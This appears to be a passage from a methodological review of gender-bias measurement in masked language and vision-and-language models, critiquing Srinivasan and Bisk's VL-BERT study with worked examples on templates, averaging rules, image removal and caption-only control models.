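An entity that is a single token in one model may be several tokens in another. In the main test sentences of Kauf and Ivanova, BERT's tokenizer split 19.6% of the words and RoBERTa's split 40.3%. A tester can drop every word that any of the models splits, but this raises the share of common words in the list.

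The alternative is Kauf and Ivanova's left-to-right method. For an entity of two pieces, w₁ and w₂, it gives

ln p(E | g) = ln p(w₁ | both pieces masked) + ln p(w₂ | w₁ visible).

They also tried keeping every piece of a word masked throughout, but this penalised split words too heavily, because the model had to guess the end of a word without seeing its beginning. The choice of method affects results even when two sentences are almost identical. On a grammar benchmark of such pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.7% with the left-to-right method and 85.4% with either of the others.

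With the left-to-right method, the number of gaps still reveals how many tokens the word has. When there are two gaps, one-token words are no longer candidates, so the raw probabilities of entities with different numbers of tokens are not comparable. Comparing the same entity's probability for a man and a woman is safer, because both sentences have the same number of gaps.

### Combining the results

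Testers usually report either the average score or the percentage of words with a score above zero. The percentage is easy to understand but ignores the size of each score. If many scores are near zero, a small shift in all of them can change the sign of dozens, which may partly explain why Seshadri and colleagues' percentages changed so much. Pikuliak and colleagues report both numbers with confidence intervals. For the StereoSet items, RoBERTa chose the stereotypical word in 71% of the originals and 64% of the gender-swapped versions, each plus or minus about six points.

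Averaging over templates can hide large differences between them. Two wordings that give 71% and 3% have an average of 37%, which is close to neither, so papers should report the spread alongside the average.

Different measures may also disagree about which models are more biased. Delobelle and colleagues applied several measures to five models, using each measure's original templates and words. Kurita and colleagues' log-probability score correlated at only 0.03 with the CrowS-Pairs score and at −0.38 with the sentence version of WEAT. With only five models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant, so these values are rough. Delobelle and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the templates. They recommend using measures that do not use embeddings directly, such as Kurita's, alongside tests on practical tasks.

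Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, raised the correlation between gender bias measures from 0.3 to 0.90 by having language models paraphrase the prompts and then selecting the combination that gave the highest agreement. This shows how much wording matters, but it is weak evidence that the measures capture the same thing, because picking the best of many combinations raises a correlation even when the differences are random. A tester who chooses templates after seeing the scores can get almost any result in the same way.

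### Scores change during training

Even with fixed templates and words, the score depends on when training stopped. Tang and Jiang scored 923 professions at 62 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one RoBERTa training run. The ratio of "he" to "she" still fluctuated in the second half of the run, long after the model had nearly stopped improving at its training task. Its standard deviation was 21% of its mean for the steadiest profession and 95% for the least steady.

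Tang and Jiang also compared five BERT models whose training differed only in the random seed. The scores of individual professions correlated at about 0.60 between runs, even after averaging over the later checkpoints. Scores were not noticeably steadier when certainty was high or when the profession was more frequent, so a template can pass the certainty check and still give an unstable result. The prior correction added more noise because a single template supplied the prior for every profession.

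Results for the whole list were more stable than results for individual entities, and some pairs of checkpoints correlated above 0.80. An average over many entities is therefore more reliable than a claim about a single one, such as that a particular model associates plumbers with men.

### Rewording tests on current models

These effects also occur in newer models. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) reworded a test of geographic bias for GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, two models that output probabilities over a fixed set of answers. The models rated the intelligence of residents in 500 places, and the researchers measured bias as the correlation between these ratings and infant mortality, a stand-in for poverty.

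With place names, Jev's correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 under all five versions of the prompt. GPT-6 Luna's was −0.62 with the original prompt, −0.42 with a reworded introduction and −0.01 with a reversed rating scale. When the prompt gave coordinates instead, reversing the scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate from 10% to 61%. Refusals are a useful warning, like low certainty in a masked model. However, reversing a scale is a bigger change than a paraphrase, and it made Jev fail a factual control question it could otherwise answer.

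*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, 20 of them about gender. Across five equivalent questions, 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. Some of this variation was random, since 6.3% of answers changed even when the same question was repeated three times, compared with 10.5% across three equivalent questions. Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 points with the wording, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

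Gan and colleagues also measured the benefit of using more templates. With 200 answers per model, the result from a single template differed from that of the full set of 360 templates by 10.6 points on average. Spreading the 200 answers over randomly chosen templates and stereotypes cut this error to 1.9 points. Their templates also varied the task, role and tone, so using only paraphrases would probably help less.

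### A procedure

For a fill-in-the-blank test, these results suggest the following steps:

1. Choose the gender words and the entity list before scoring anything, and publish both. Check how every model under test splits each word.
2. Write several paraphrases of the template, say five or more, and have someone else confirm that they mean the same. Vary the tense only on purpose.
3. Compute the certainty of each template. Set the minimum in advance, and report any template that fails it.
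4. Look up how common each entity is and check whether frequency predicts the scores. Repeat the analysis without the rarest words.
5. Score each template separately. Report the average, the lowest and highest results, and how many entities change from a male to a female association between templates.

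## Adding an image: three comparisons

In a text-only test, the tester can change only the sentence. VL-BERT's input also includes a photograph, so the tester can instead change the person in the picture, or keep the input the same and compare VL-BERT with BERT, whose weights it started from. Srinivasan and Bisk made all three comparisons in a study released in 2021 and published in 2022 at a workshop on gender bias in language processing.

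### One score with three baselines

Srinivasan and Bisk hide the entity E and score its association with a gendered agent g as

S(E,g) = ln [ p(E | g) / p(E | baseline) ].

A positive score means that the entity is more probable than under the baseline. The bias score, B(E) = S(E,female) − S(E,male), is positive for a female association. The three versions of S(E,g) differ in their baseline. For "beer" and a man, they are:

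| Score | Input | Baseline | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining shift | VL-BERT with "The man is drinking [MASK]" and no image | BERT with the same sentence | the model |
| Language-context score | VL-BERT with "The man is drinking [MASK]" and a photograph | "The person is drinking [MASK]" with the same photograph | the word |
| Visual-context score | VL-BERT with "The person is drinking [MASK]" and photographs of men | the same sentence with no image | the image |

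The pretraining shift measures how an association changed after BERT's weights were trained further on captioned images. The other two scores measure how strongly the finished model responds to gender in the caption and in the picture.

Srinivasan and Bisk's general definition of the baseline is the same input with a gender-neutral agent, but only the language-context score works that way. For the pretraining shift, the baseline sentence still contains "man" and the model changes. For the visual-context score, the baseline has no photograph, which removes the beer as well as the man. A visible beer should make "beer" more probable whoever is holding it, so a high visual-context score for men is not evidence of a male association until the tester compares it with the score for women.

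### Which baselines cancel

Subtracting one score from the other removes two of the three baselines, just as it removed the prior when a text-only model predicted the entity. For a single photograph I, the probability with "person" drops out of the language-context scores:

B(E) = ln p(E | woman, I) − ln p(E | man, I).

Suppose VL-BERT gives "purse" a probability of 0.30 when the caption mentions a woman, 0.06 when it mentions a man and 0.15 when it mentions a person. The female score is ln 2, the male score is ln 0.4, and the bias score is ln 5, or 1.61. A different value for "person" would move both scores by the same amount:

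| Probability with "person" | Female score | Male score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.69 | −0.92 | 1.61 |
| 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | −0.51 | −2.12 | 1.61 |

The two separate scores still help interpret the difference. In the first row, "woman" doubles the probability of "purse" and "man" cuts it by more than half, while in the second row both words raise it. This interpretation is valid only if "person" is neutral for the model. If the training captions used "person" mostly for men, "person" and "man" would give similar probabilities, and the whole difference would seem to come from "woman". The bias score doesn't depend on "person", so a tester who needs only that score can skip the "person" captions.

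The no-image baseline cancels too, because the model's probability for "beer" without a photograph is one number that serves both genders:

B(E) = ln p̂(E | photographs of women) − ln p̂(E | photographs of men),

where p̂ is the average probability over the photographs. Any doubt about whether VL-BERT handles a missing image sensibly therefore affects the two visual-context scores but not their difference.

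BERT's probabilities do not cancel. The female score uses BERT's probability with "woman" and the male score uses its probability with "man", so the result is a difference of differences:

B(E) = [ ln p_VL(E | woman) − ln p_VL(E | man) ] − [ ln p_BERT(E | woman) − ln p_BERT(E | man) ].

The first bracket is VL-BERT's gender gap and the second is BERT's. In an invented example, BERT gives "purse" a probability of 0.010 with "woman" and 0.001 with "man", while VL-BERT gives it 0.008 and 0.002. BERT's gap is ln 10 = 2.30 and VL-BERT's is ln 4 = 1.39, so the bias score for the pretraining shift is −0.92. The negative score means that VL-BERT associates "purse" with women less strongly than BERT does, though the association is still strong in both models.

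### Two ways of averaging over photographs

With several photographs per entity, the tester has to average, and Srinivasan and Bisk do so differently for the two scores that use images. For the language-context score, they take the logarithm for each photograph and average the results:

S(E,g) = mean of ln [ p(E | g, I) / p(E | person, I) ].

For the visual-context score, they average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm:

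S(E,g) = ln [ mean of p(E | I) / p(E | no image) ].

The order can decide the sign of the result. Take an invented case with two photographs of women and two of men:

| Photographs | First | Second | Average probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | −2.355 |
| Men | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | −1.204 |

The rule for the visual-context score gives B = ln(0.455/0.300) = +0.42, a female association. Averaging logarithms instead gives B = −2.355 + 1.204 = −1.15, a fairly strong male association. The sign changes because the average probability depends mostly on the photograph with 0.90, and the average logarithm mostly on the one with 0.01.

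The two rules differ most when the photographs of one gender vary more than those of the other. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and the gap grows with the spread, to about v/2 if the log-probabilities roughly follow a bell curve with variance v. Suppose the log-probabilities have the same average for both genders, but a standard deviation of 1.5 for photographs of women and 0.5 for photographs of men. Averaging logarithms then gives a bias score of 0, while averaging probabilities gives (2.25 − 0.25)/2 = 1.0. The second score looks like a female association by a factor of 2.7, but it only reflects the greater variety among the photographs of women.

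Both rules are reasonable. The average probability is the chance that the model would fill in "purse" if we picked a photograph at random and then drew a word from the model's probabilities. The average logarithm gives the typical ratio between the two genders' probabilities, though one tiny and poorly estimated probability can distort it. But we can meaningfully compare the sizes of a language-context score and a visual-context score only if both use the same rule. Srinivasan and Bisk give the probabilities for just two of their photographs, so a reader cannot recalculate their visual-context scores from the paper. Researchers who run a new test should publish the probability for every photograph.

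### Six entities

Srinivasan and Bisk chose three pairs of entities, each with one stereotypically female and one stereotypically male word, and wrote one template for each pair:

- **Purse and briefcase:** "The [AGENT] is carrying a [MASK]."
- **Apron and suit:** "The [AGENT] is wearing a [MASK]."
- **Wine and beer:** "The [AGENT] is drinking [MASK]."

Srinivasan and Bisk picked these words because they consider the stereotypes harmful, such as the housewife in an apron and the male breadwinner in a suit. They collected twelve photographs of each entity, six with men and six with women, for a total of 72. To avoid guessing gender from appearance, they used only pictures of people who identified themselves as male or female. All of these people also identified themselves as white or black, and Srinivasan and Bisk list this narrow range as a limitation.

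The results differed from one entity to the next:

| Entity | Pretraining shift | Language-context score | Visual-context score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | down for women, up for men | much higher with "woman" | higher for women |
| Briefcase | up for both, more for men | clear gender difference | higher for men |
| Apron | down for both, more for women | clear gender difference | higher for women |
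| Suit | down for both | similar for both | small difference |
| Wine | falls more for women | similar for both | small difference |
| Beer | falls more for women | clear gender difference | higher for men |

VL-BERT showed clear gender differences for purse, briefcase, apron and beer, whether the gender was in the caption or in the picture. It showed little difference for suit and wine in either case, although people consider them gendered too, so it does not reproduce every stereotype about an object. The agreement between the caption and picture scores is encouraging because they come from different inputs.

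However, each result comes from a single template, and a template's wording can change a score a great deal. The clothing template puts "a" before the gap, which is correct for "suit" but not for "apron". The wrong article probably makes "apron" less likely for men and women alike, in which case most of the effect cancels in the bias score. It would still distort any direct comparison of the two words' probabilities.

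### Forty entities without images

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Srinivasan and Bisk drew up a list of 50 entities and asked ten people about the gender stereotype attached to each. They kept the 40 on which a majority agreed on a stereotyped label. For each one they used a template like those above, removed the image, and calculated

B(E) = ln [ p(E | woman) / p(E | man) ]

for VL-BERT and again for BERT.

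For most of the 40 entities, the sign of VL-BERT's score matched the stereotype. Srinivasan and Bisk plot the scores but do not state how many matched. The exact number matters because a model that assigned signs at random would match 21 or more of the 40 nearly half the time, but 27 or more only about 2% of the time.

A majority of ten people is also a fairly weak standard for a stereotype. If the ten had chosen at random between "masculine" and "feminine", about three quarters of the entities would still have got a majority. A third option, such as "neutral", would lower that figure a lot. *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Wang and Sang, 2022) used a much stricter standard, asking 100 people about each of 52 activities and keeping the 19 that reached 90% agreement. Many of Srinivasan and Bisk's entities would surely pass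 a stricter test too, but for a borderline word, a mismatch between model and label may only mean that the label is doubtful.

Srinivasan and Bisk present this test as support for the case study. It supports the finding about gendered words in captions, but it uses no photographs, so it adds no evidence for the findings about gender in the picture, which are still based on six entities.

### The shift towards men

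In the case study, Srinivasan and Bisk concluded that training on captioned images had shifted the entities towards men. They describe this shift for every entity except suit, for which they mention only that the probability fell for both genders. The larger test showed the same shift for most of the 40 entities. VL-BERT's bias score for these was lower than BERT's, which means a weaker female association or a stronger male one.

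A shift towards men strengthens the stereotype of "briefcase" as a man's object but weakens that of "purse" as a woman's. VL-BERT still associated "cat" with women, but less than BERT did. Some entities moved the other way, such as "cigar", which VL-BERT still associated with men, but less than BERT did. The shift is therefore different from a general growth in stereotyping. To measure that growth, a tester would check whether each score moved further from zero in its stereotypical direction.

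The shift may not even reflect a closer link between these entities and men, because softmax lowers a word's probability when another word's score rises and its own stays the same. Suppose that BERT gives "dress" a probability of 0.20 in "The woman is wearing a [MASK]" and that VL-BERT, after training on millions of captions, gives it 0.60. The total probability of all other words falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If those words keep their proportions, each one's probability halves, and its female score falls by ln 2 = 0.69. If nothing changes in the sentence about a man, "apron", "suit" and "hat" all shift towards men by 0.69, although the model has learned only that captions often mention women in dresses.

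If neutral words such as "hat" or "coat" moved towards men as much as "apron" did, the shift would be a general effect of the sentence frame. Srinivasan and Bisk's list can't be used for this check because it includes only words that their panel labelled as gendered. A tester could add about twenty neutral words to each template and subtract their average shift from each entity's shift.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues warn that other factors could explain the differences between VL-BERT and BERT. One possibility is that the wording of the captions produced the shift, without any contribution from the images. Su and colleagues trained VL-BERT on 3.3 million captioned images from the web. The captions are mostly short, simple clauses, much like the templates and unlike the text BERT was trained on.

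### Whether stereotypes override the picture

The best-known claim from Srinivasan and Bisk's study is that VL-BERT often follows a stereotype when the picture shows something else. Lee and colleagues wrote in their survey that the model "always" associates women with purses and men with briefcases, and they credited the finding to VL-BERT's developers. The study's results do not support "always" and provide little support for "often".

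A bias score compares the probability of one word across two genders, so it cannot show that a stereotype has overridden the picture. An override means that the model gives the wrong word a higher probability than the right one for a particular photograph. If "purse" had a probability of 0.90 in photographs of women with purses and 0.60 in photographs of men with purses, the bias score would be 0.41, even though "purse" would be the most probable word for both sets of photographs.

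The direct evidence consists of two photographs, for which Srinivasan and Bisk give the probabilities of both words:

| Photograph | "Purse" | "Briefcase" |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a purse | 0.0018 | 0.4944 |
| Woman with a briefcase | 0.084 | 0.067 |

The first photograph shows that VL-BERT can be badly wrong about an object in plain view. It rated "briefcase" about 275 times as probable as "purse". The second photograph is much weaker evidence, because "purse" was only 1.25 times as probable as "briefcase" and the two words together had just 15% of the probability. The model's first choice may well have been another word.

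Even in the first photograph, something other than the man's gender may have caused the error. His purse may have looked like a briefcase, he may have been wearing a suit or standing in an office, or the object detector may have produced a poor region for the bag. To attribute the error to gender, a tester would need to show that it disappears when a woman carries the same bag in the same place.

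With more photographs, a tester could measure how much the object and the person each contribute. For every photograph, calculate

D(I) = ln p(purse | I) − ln p(briefcase | I).

D is positive if the model prefers "purse" and negative if it prefers "briefcase". It also equals the difference between the two words' scores before softmax, so a gain by some third word cannot affect it. For the two published photographs, D is −5.6 and +0.2. The tester then averages D over each combination of person and bag. Here are two invented models:

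| Photographs | Average D, model A | Average D, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with purses | +3 | +5 |
| Men with purses | −1 | +1 |
| Women with briefcases | +1 | −1 |
| Men with briefcases | −3 | −5 |

Replacing a man with a woman raises D by 4 in both models, so they are equally sensitive to gender. But replacing a briefcase with a purse raises D by only 2 in model A, compared with 6 in model B. The stereotype therefore overrides the picture in model A, which names the wrong bag for men with purses and women with briefcases. Model B names the right bag in all four cases.

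Srinivasan and Bisk do not report this comparison, although their 24 photographs of bags already fall into these four groups, with six in each. *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation* (2023) similarly compares a model's output for images that fit a stereotype with its output for images that do not.

### What six photographs per gender can show

Six photographs are too few to estimate how often overrides happen. If VL-BERT ranked "briefcase" above "purse" only for the published photograph of a man with a purse, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from under 1% to 64%. If it made the same error on all six, the interval would run from 54% to 100%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but Srinivasan and Bisk collected their photographs by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger.

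The visual-context bias score has a similar problem, because the photographs of women and men differ in much more than gender. Suppose the log-probabilities for photographs of the same gender have a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in probability. If we average the log-probabilities over six photographs per gender, the two averages must differ by about 1.3, a factor of 3.6, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A standard deviation that large is quite plausible. When Zhang and colleagues tested ALBEF on photographs of people shopping, the probability of "shopping" varied more among people of the same gender than between men and women.

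The language-context score suffers less from this problem. Each photograph appears once with "man" and once with "woman", so much of the effect of its individual features cancels out, and the tester has twelve paired comparisons for each entity. The drawback is that half of these inputs conflict, pairing a caption about a man with a picture of a woman or the reverse.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many examples it takes to show that a classifier treats two groups differently. Establishing a difference of five percentage points in accuracy with 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing gender bias in how systems resolve pronouns, had 3,160, enough to establish only differences of 9.75 points or more. With twelve examples, the same formula requires a difference of more than 100 points, which is impossible.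 This standard is too strict here because the formula assumes the largest possible variance and applies to accuracy, not log-probabilities.

Twelve photographs can still be enough to detect a large and consistent difference. If the model gave "purse" a higher probability with each of the six photographs of women than with any of the six photographs of men, the result would be hard to attribute to chance. Only 2 of the 924 possible ways to assign the gender labels would separate the two groups completely, in one direction or the other. The cause could still be something other than gender, such as larger or more visible purses in the photographs of women.

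## Removing the image and comparing with a text-only model

To measure the pretraining shift, Srinivasan and Bisk ran VL-BERT without photographs so they could compare it with BERT, which accepts only text. VL-BERT normally receives image elements, so the tester has to decide what to put in their place, and each choice may give different probabilities.

### Ways to leave out the image

The simplest option is to give the model only the words. A single-stream model such as VisualBERT needs no changes for this, because its input sequence only becomes shorter. LXMERT has a separate encoder that requires an image, so the tester has to remove that encoder and set to zero the information that the word representations would have received from the image regions.

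The tester can also keep the image elements and fill them with zeros. These still affect the model's output, because attention weights add up to one and each empty element takes a share that would otherwise go to the words. "The man is drinking [MASK]." has eight tokens, counting the full stop and the markers at each end, and VisualBERT normally receives 36 image regions. If every token and region got equal attention, the empty regions would take 82% of it.

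Another filler is the average of the features from many training images. This average is closer to the model's training inputs, but it may not be gender-neutral. If the training photographs show more men than women, the average probably leans towards men too. Finally, the tester can use a black, white or noise image, though an object detector can return object regions even for a black image.

*How to Adapt Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models to a Text-only Input?* (Hagström and Johansson, 2022) compares seven methods on LXMERT, VisualBERT and CLIP-BERT, a single-stream model that represents each image with one vector from CLIP. Hagström and Johansson tested some of the options above, and also trained the models further on text alone and tuned filler vectors for each model. For CLIP-BERT, they also used CLIP to predict image features from the sentence.

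On GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the choice of method changed a model's average score by at most 2.3 points out of 100. However, each model got extra training on every GLUE task, so it could have adapted to the missing image.

A fill-in-the-blank test gives the model no such chance, and neither does Visual Property Norms, the other test that Hagström and Johansson used. The model fills gaps such as "a mug has a [MASK]", and it scores well if it ranks the properties that people list for each object near the top. These are the median scores over nine templates, where "caption text" means LXMERT's training text, a mixture of captions and questions about images:

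| In place of the image | CLIP-BERT | LXMERT | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.3 | 42.8 | 29.0 |
| Zero vectors | 39.3 | 35.2 | 7.1 |
| Averaged features | 33.1 | 37.3 | 29.8 |
| Black image | 41.8 | 42.1 | 25.6 |
| Vectors tuned on caption text | 48.2 | 37.2 | 34.5 |
| Vectors tuned on Wikipedia | 33.3 | 28.5 | 20.1 |
| Nothing, after further training on caption text | 44.5 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
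| Nothing, after further training on Wikipedia | 41.5 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| Features predicted from the sentence | 31.4 | – | – |

Using zero vectors lowered VisualBERT's score from 29.0 to 7.1. It lowered CLIP-BERT's score much less, perhaps because CLIP-BERT has only one image element to fill instead of 36. No method was best for all three models, and many of the other differences are too small to interpret because the scores varied between templates with standard deviations of 3 to 14 points.

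The tuned vectors' performance depended on the text used to tune them. This is a good reason to avoid them in a bias test, because that text could add its own gender associations.

Visual Property Norms measures knowledge of objects, and a method of removing the image that preserves this knowledge could still change the gap between "man" and "woman". A careful tester would therefore calculate the bias scores with at least two methods, such as leaving out the visual elements and using a black image, and treat any entity whose score changes sign between methods as unresolved.

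### Text without a picture in VL-BERT's training

VL-BERT is better suited to a missing image than most vision-and-language models because half of its training examples were plain text, with a learned vector in place of the image feature. Su and colleagues added these examples to keep the model from overfitting to short, simple captions. Using the same vector in a test matches this training much more closely than using zeros or a black image. Srinivasan and Bisk write only that they remove the visual input, so anyone repeating their test has to decide how to remove it.

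Even the learned vector may not be neutral, because during training it appeared only with text from books and Wikipedia, while captions always came with an image. VL-BERT may therefore have learned to associate the vector with book or encyclopedia prose. If so, the model's probabilities without an image reflect the captions less than they should, and the pretraining shift understates what it learned from the captions.

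The multimodal training of VisualBERT, LXMERT and CLIP-BERT always paired text with an image. VisualBERT and CLIP-BERT had at least started from BERT's weights, but LXMERT had not. FLAVA's training included text without images, yet its text encoder scored only 30.7 on Visual Property Norms, compared with 39.0 for BERT, so familiarity with text-only input is evidently not enough for a good score.

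### Missing images and confidence in newer models

Generative models have a similar problem. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave text-only multiple-choice questions to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model it was built on. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL and its text-only relative:

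| Model | Takes images | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | no | 53.9% | 0.201 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 39.8% | 0.420 |
| Qwen2.5 | no | 83.4% | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | yes | 81.0% | 0.078 |

Without an image, LLaVA-1.5 was less accurate than Vicuna and far more overconfident. Qwen2.5-VL differed from Qwen2.5 in the same way but less strongly, and some of that difference may arise because only the Qwen2.5-VL version was trained to follow instructions.

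Uninformative fillers did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tried zero vectors, repeated spaces, random vectors, and black and white images. Most made little difference to LLaVA-1.5, and some made its accuracy and calibration worse.

Relevant pictures did help. When Kim and colleagues replaced photographs with written descriptions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about the photographs fell from 88% to 72%, and its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.25. They then generated new pictures from the same descriptions, which brought accuracy back up to 84% and calibration error down to 0.15. The new pictures could hardly contain more information about the originals than the descriptions did, so part of the decline must have come from having no image at all.

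Overconfidence can inflate a bias score even if the associations have not changed. Suppose a model's score before softmax is one point higher for "beer" than for "wine" when the person is a man, and equal for the two words when the person is a woman. The log ratio of the two words' probabilities then differs by 1 between the genders. If a missing image made the model double all its scores, the difference would be 2, although the ranking of the words would stay the same.

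Kim and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.095 by dividing all its scores by a single constant, which left its accuracy unchanged. This suggests that some of the model's overconfidence came from the scale of its scores. They did not test masked models or gender, but the same effect could make a vision-and-language model look more biased than BERT when both run on text alone.

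### The training text also changed

Even if the image could be removed perfectly, a difference between VL-BERT and BERT might not come from images. VL-BERT's training continued after BERT's had stopped, and Tang and Jiang found with RoBERTa's checkpoints that continued training can change gender scores by itself. VL-BERT's training text also included captions, which describe visible scenes and so mention what people wear and carry far more often than an encyclopedia does.

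Hagström and Johansson's results show how much the text can matter. They trained several versions of BERT without any images and compared them on Visual Property Norms:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| BERT | 39.0 |
| BERT, further trained on Wikipedia | 35.5 |
| BERT, further trained on caption text | 49.1 |
| BERT's design, trained from scratch on caption text | 44.3 |
| LXMERT without visual elements | 42.8 |

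Further training on caption text raised BERT's score by ten points, higher than any of the three multimodal models scored with any method. Training on the same amount of Wikipedia text did not help, so the improvement came from the kind of text and not just from more training.

LXMERT scored slightly lower than a text-only model trained from scratch on the same text. This is a fairer comparison than the original BERT, because LXMERT did not start from BERT's weights. LXMERT's 3.8-point gain over the original BERT therefore does not show that the images raised its score.

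### "Person" in Conceptual Captions

VL-BERT's captions came from a dataset that Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Conceptual Captions*. It uses alt text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. Software filtered the descriptions and replaced names with general words. In an example from Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet". *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) gives another, in which a description of Justin Timberlake at a named festival in Tennessee became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) found no proper names in the dataset's captions.

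This procedure removes a lot of information about gender. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart, who both became "actor". The procedure also changes the meaning of "person", one of the general words the software used. In ordinary English "person" can refer to anyone, but in these captions it must often replace the name of a particular individual, probably a public figure for whom the software had no more specific label. "Man" and "woman" are left mainly for people whom the original description did not name.

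"Person" may therefore be a poor neutral word for VL-BERT. The model could associate it with red carpets, stages and sports grounds, and so with suits and gowns. It could also associate "person" with one gender if most of the people whose names the word replaced were of that gender. To check for this, a tester can compare an entity's probability with "person" to its probabilities with "man" and "woman". If the probability with "person" is close to the probability with "man" across many entities, including those associated with women, the model treats "person" much like "man".

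This problem would not affect the language-context bias score, because the probability with "person" cancels out. It could affect the visual-context score, because "person" stays in the caption with every photograph. If the word suggests a man, it conflicts with each photograph of a woman and could weaken the effect of her gender.

The problem may be larger in models trained on Conceptual 12M, a later dataset of 12 million image-text pairs. Changpinyo and colleagues kept most of the original wording but replaced people's names with a special marker for a person. This changed about a quarter of the texts and made "person" much more frequent than in the earlier dataset. They reported no large biases in a preliminary check of which words occur with "man" and "woman".

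### Stronger bias or a shift towards men

Zhang and colleagues also compared vision-and-language models with BERT after removing the images. They tested ALBEF, ViLT and TCL, another dual-stream model. For each activity or occupation, they measured how much the log-probability of the hidden word changed when they swapped the gendered word in the sentence:

| Model | Activities (52) | Occupations (13) |
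|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ViLT | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| ALBEF | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| TCL | 0.59 | 0.71 |

If the logarithms are natural, ALBEF's 0.53 means that one gender is 1.7 times as probable as the other, while BERT's 0.15 means it is 1.2 times as probable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from images and text together generally makes a model's language more biased.

The difference is large and appears in all three models, but its cause is uncertain. The captions alone could have produced it, and ViLT did not start from BERT's weights.

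The missing image may also have inflated the scores. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they removed it, and their models had trained on images paired with text. They describe the result as stronger bias, so the table presumably averages absolute values, as their main results do. That average rises whenever scores become more erratic. A model with no gender associations, whose scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.66, would still have an average absolute value of 0.53. One way to rule this out would be to check whether the scores without images still match human stereotypes in direction.

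The comparison is easy to mistake for confirmation of Srinivasan and Bisk's finding that VL-BERT had shifted towards men. But a model can shift towards men without becoming more biased, or the reverse, as these invented scores show:

| Model | Purse | Briefcase | Average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model A, after training with images | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
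| Model B, after training with images | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Model A's biases have doubled in strength, with no overall shift towards men or women. Model B's have shifted towards men but are no stronger on average. Zhang and colleagues found a change like model A's, and Srinivasan and Bisk found one like model B's. These two results neither support nor contradict each other. A study can easily report both the average strength and the average direction of the biases, since both are calculated from the same probabilities.

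### A model trained on the same captions

A better comparison uses a text-only model trained on the same captions. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) pairs VisualBERT with a model that has the same network and training settings but was trained only on the captions. It does the same for VideoBERT, which was trained on cooking videos and transcripts of their speech.

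They then ran all the models on text-only tasks, such as choosing the practical way to do a household job, identifying who does what in a sentence, and identifying how two things in a sentence are related. The last task in the table groups uses of a noun by the adjective that described it, so that sharp knives end up together:

| Task | BERT | Captions only | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household jobs, accuracy | 60.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
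| Who does what, F1 score | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| How things are related, F1 score | 76.3 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Grouping nouns, from 0 to 1 | 0.513 | 0.537 | 0.558 |

On the household task, VisualBERT beat BERT by only 1.5 points but beat the caption-only model by 3.0. The captions apparently lowered the score and the images more than made up for it, although scores varied by about a point between runs. On the task about how things are related, VisualBERT did worse than BERT because of the captions, since adding images helped slightly.

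The text-only version of VideoBERT scored 0.693 on the noun task and the version with video scored 0.670, both far above BERT. Yun and colleagues found that the benefit of images was too small to matter for language tasks in general.

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) uses a similar control called CaptionBERT, trained from scratch on the text used to train Oscar, another BERT-based vision-and-language model. If CaptionBERT beats BERT and does about as well as the models trained with images, the kind of text matters more than the images.

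None of these control models has a published gender score here, but the calculation would be simple. If B is the bias score of each model without an image, then

B(VL-BERT) − B(BERT) = [ B(VL-BERT) − B(captions only) ] + [ B(captions only) − B(BERT) ].

The first bracket estimates the effect of the images, and the second estimates the effect of the captions and the additional training. In an invented example, "purse" has a bias score of 2.30 in BERT, 1.50 in a caption-only model and 1.39 in VL-BERT. The total shift is −0.91, towards men. The captions and the additional training account for −0.80 of it, and the images account for −0.11.

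A text-only control for VL-BERT would start from BERT's weights and train on the text of Conceptual Captions, books and Wikipedia, in the same proportions and for the same number of steps as VL-BERT. The tester would need to train both models several times, because gender scores vary with the random seed.

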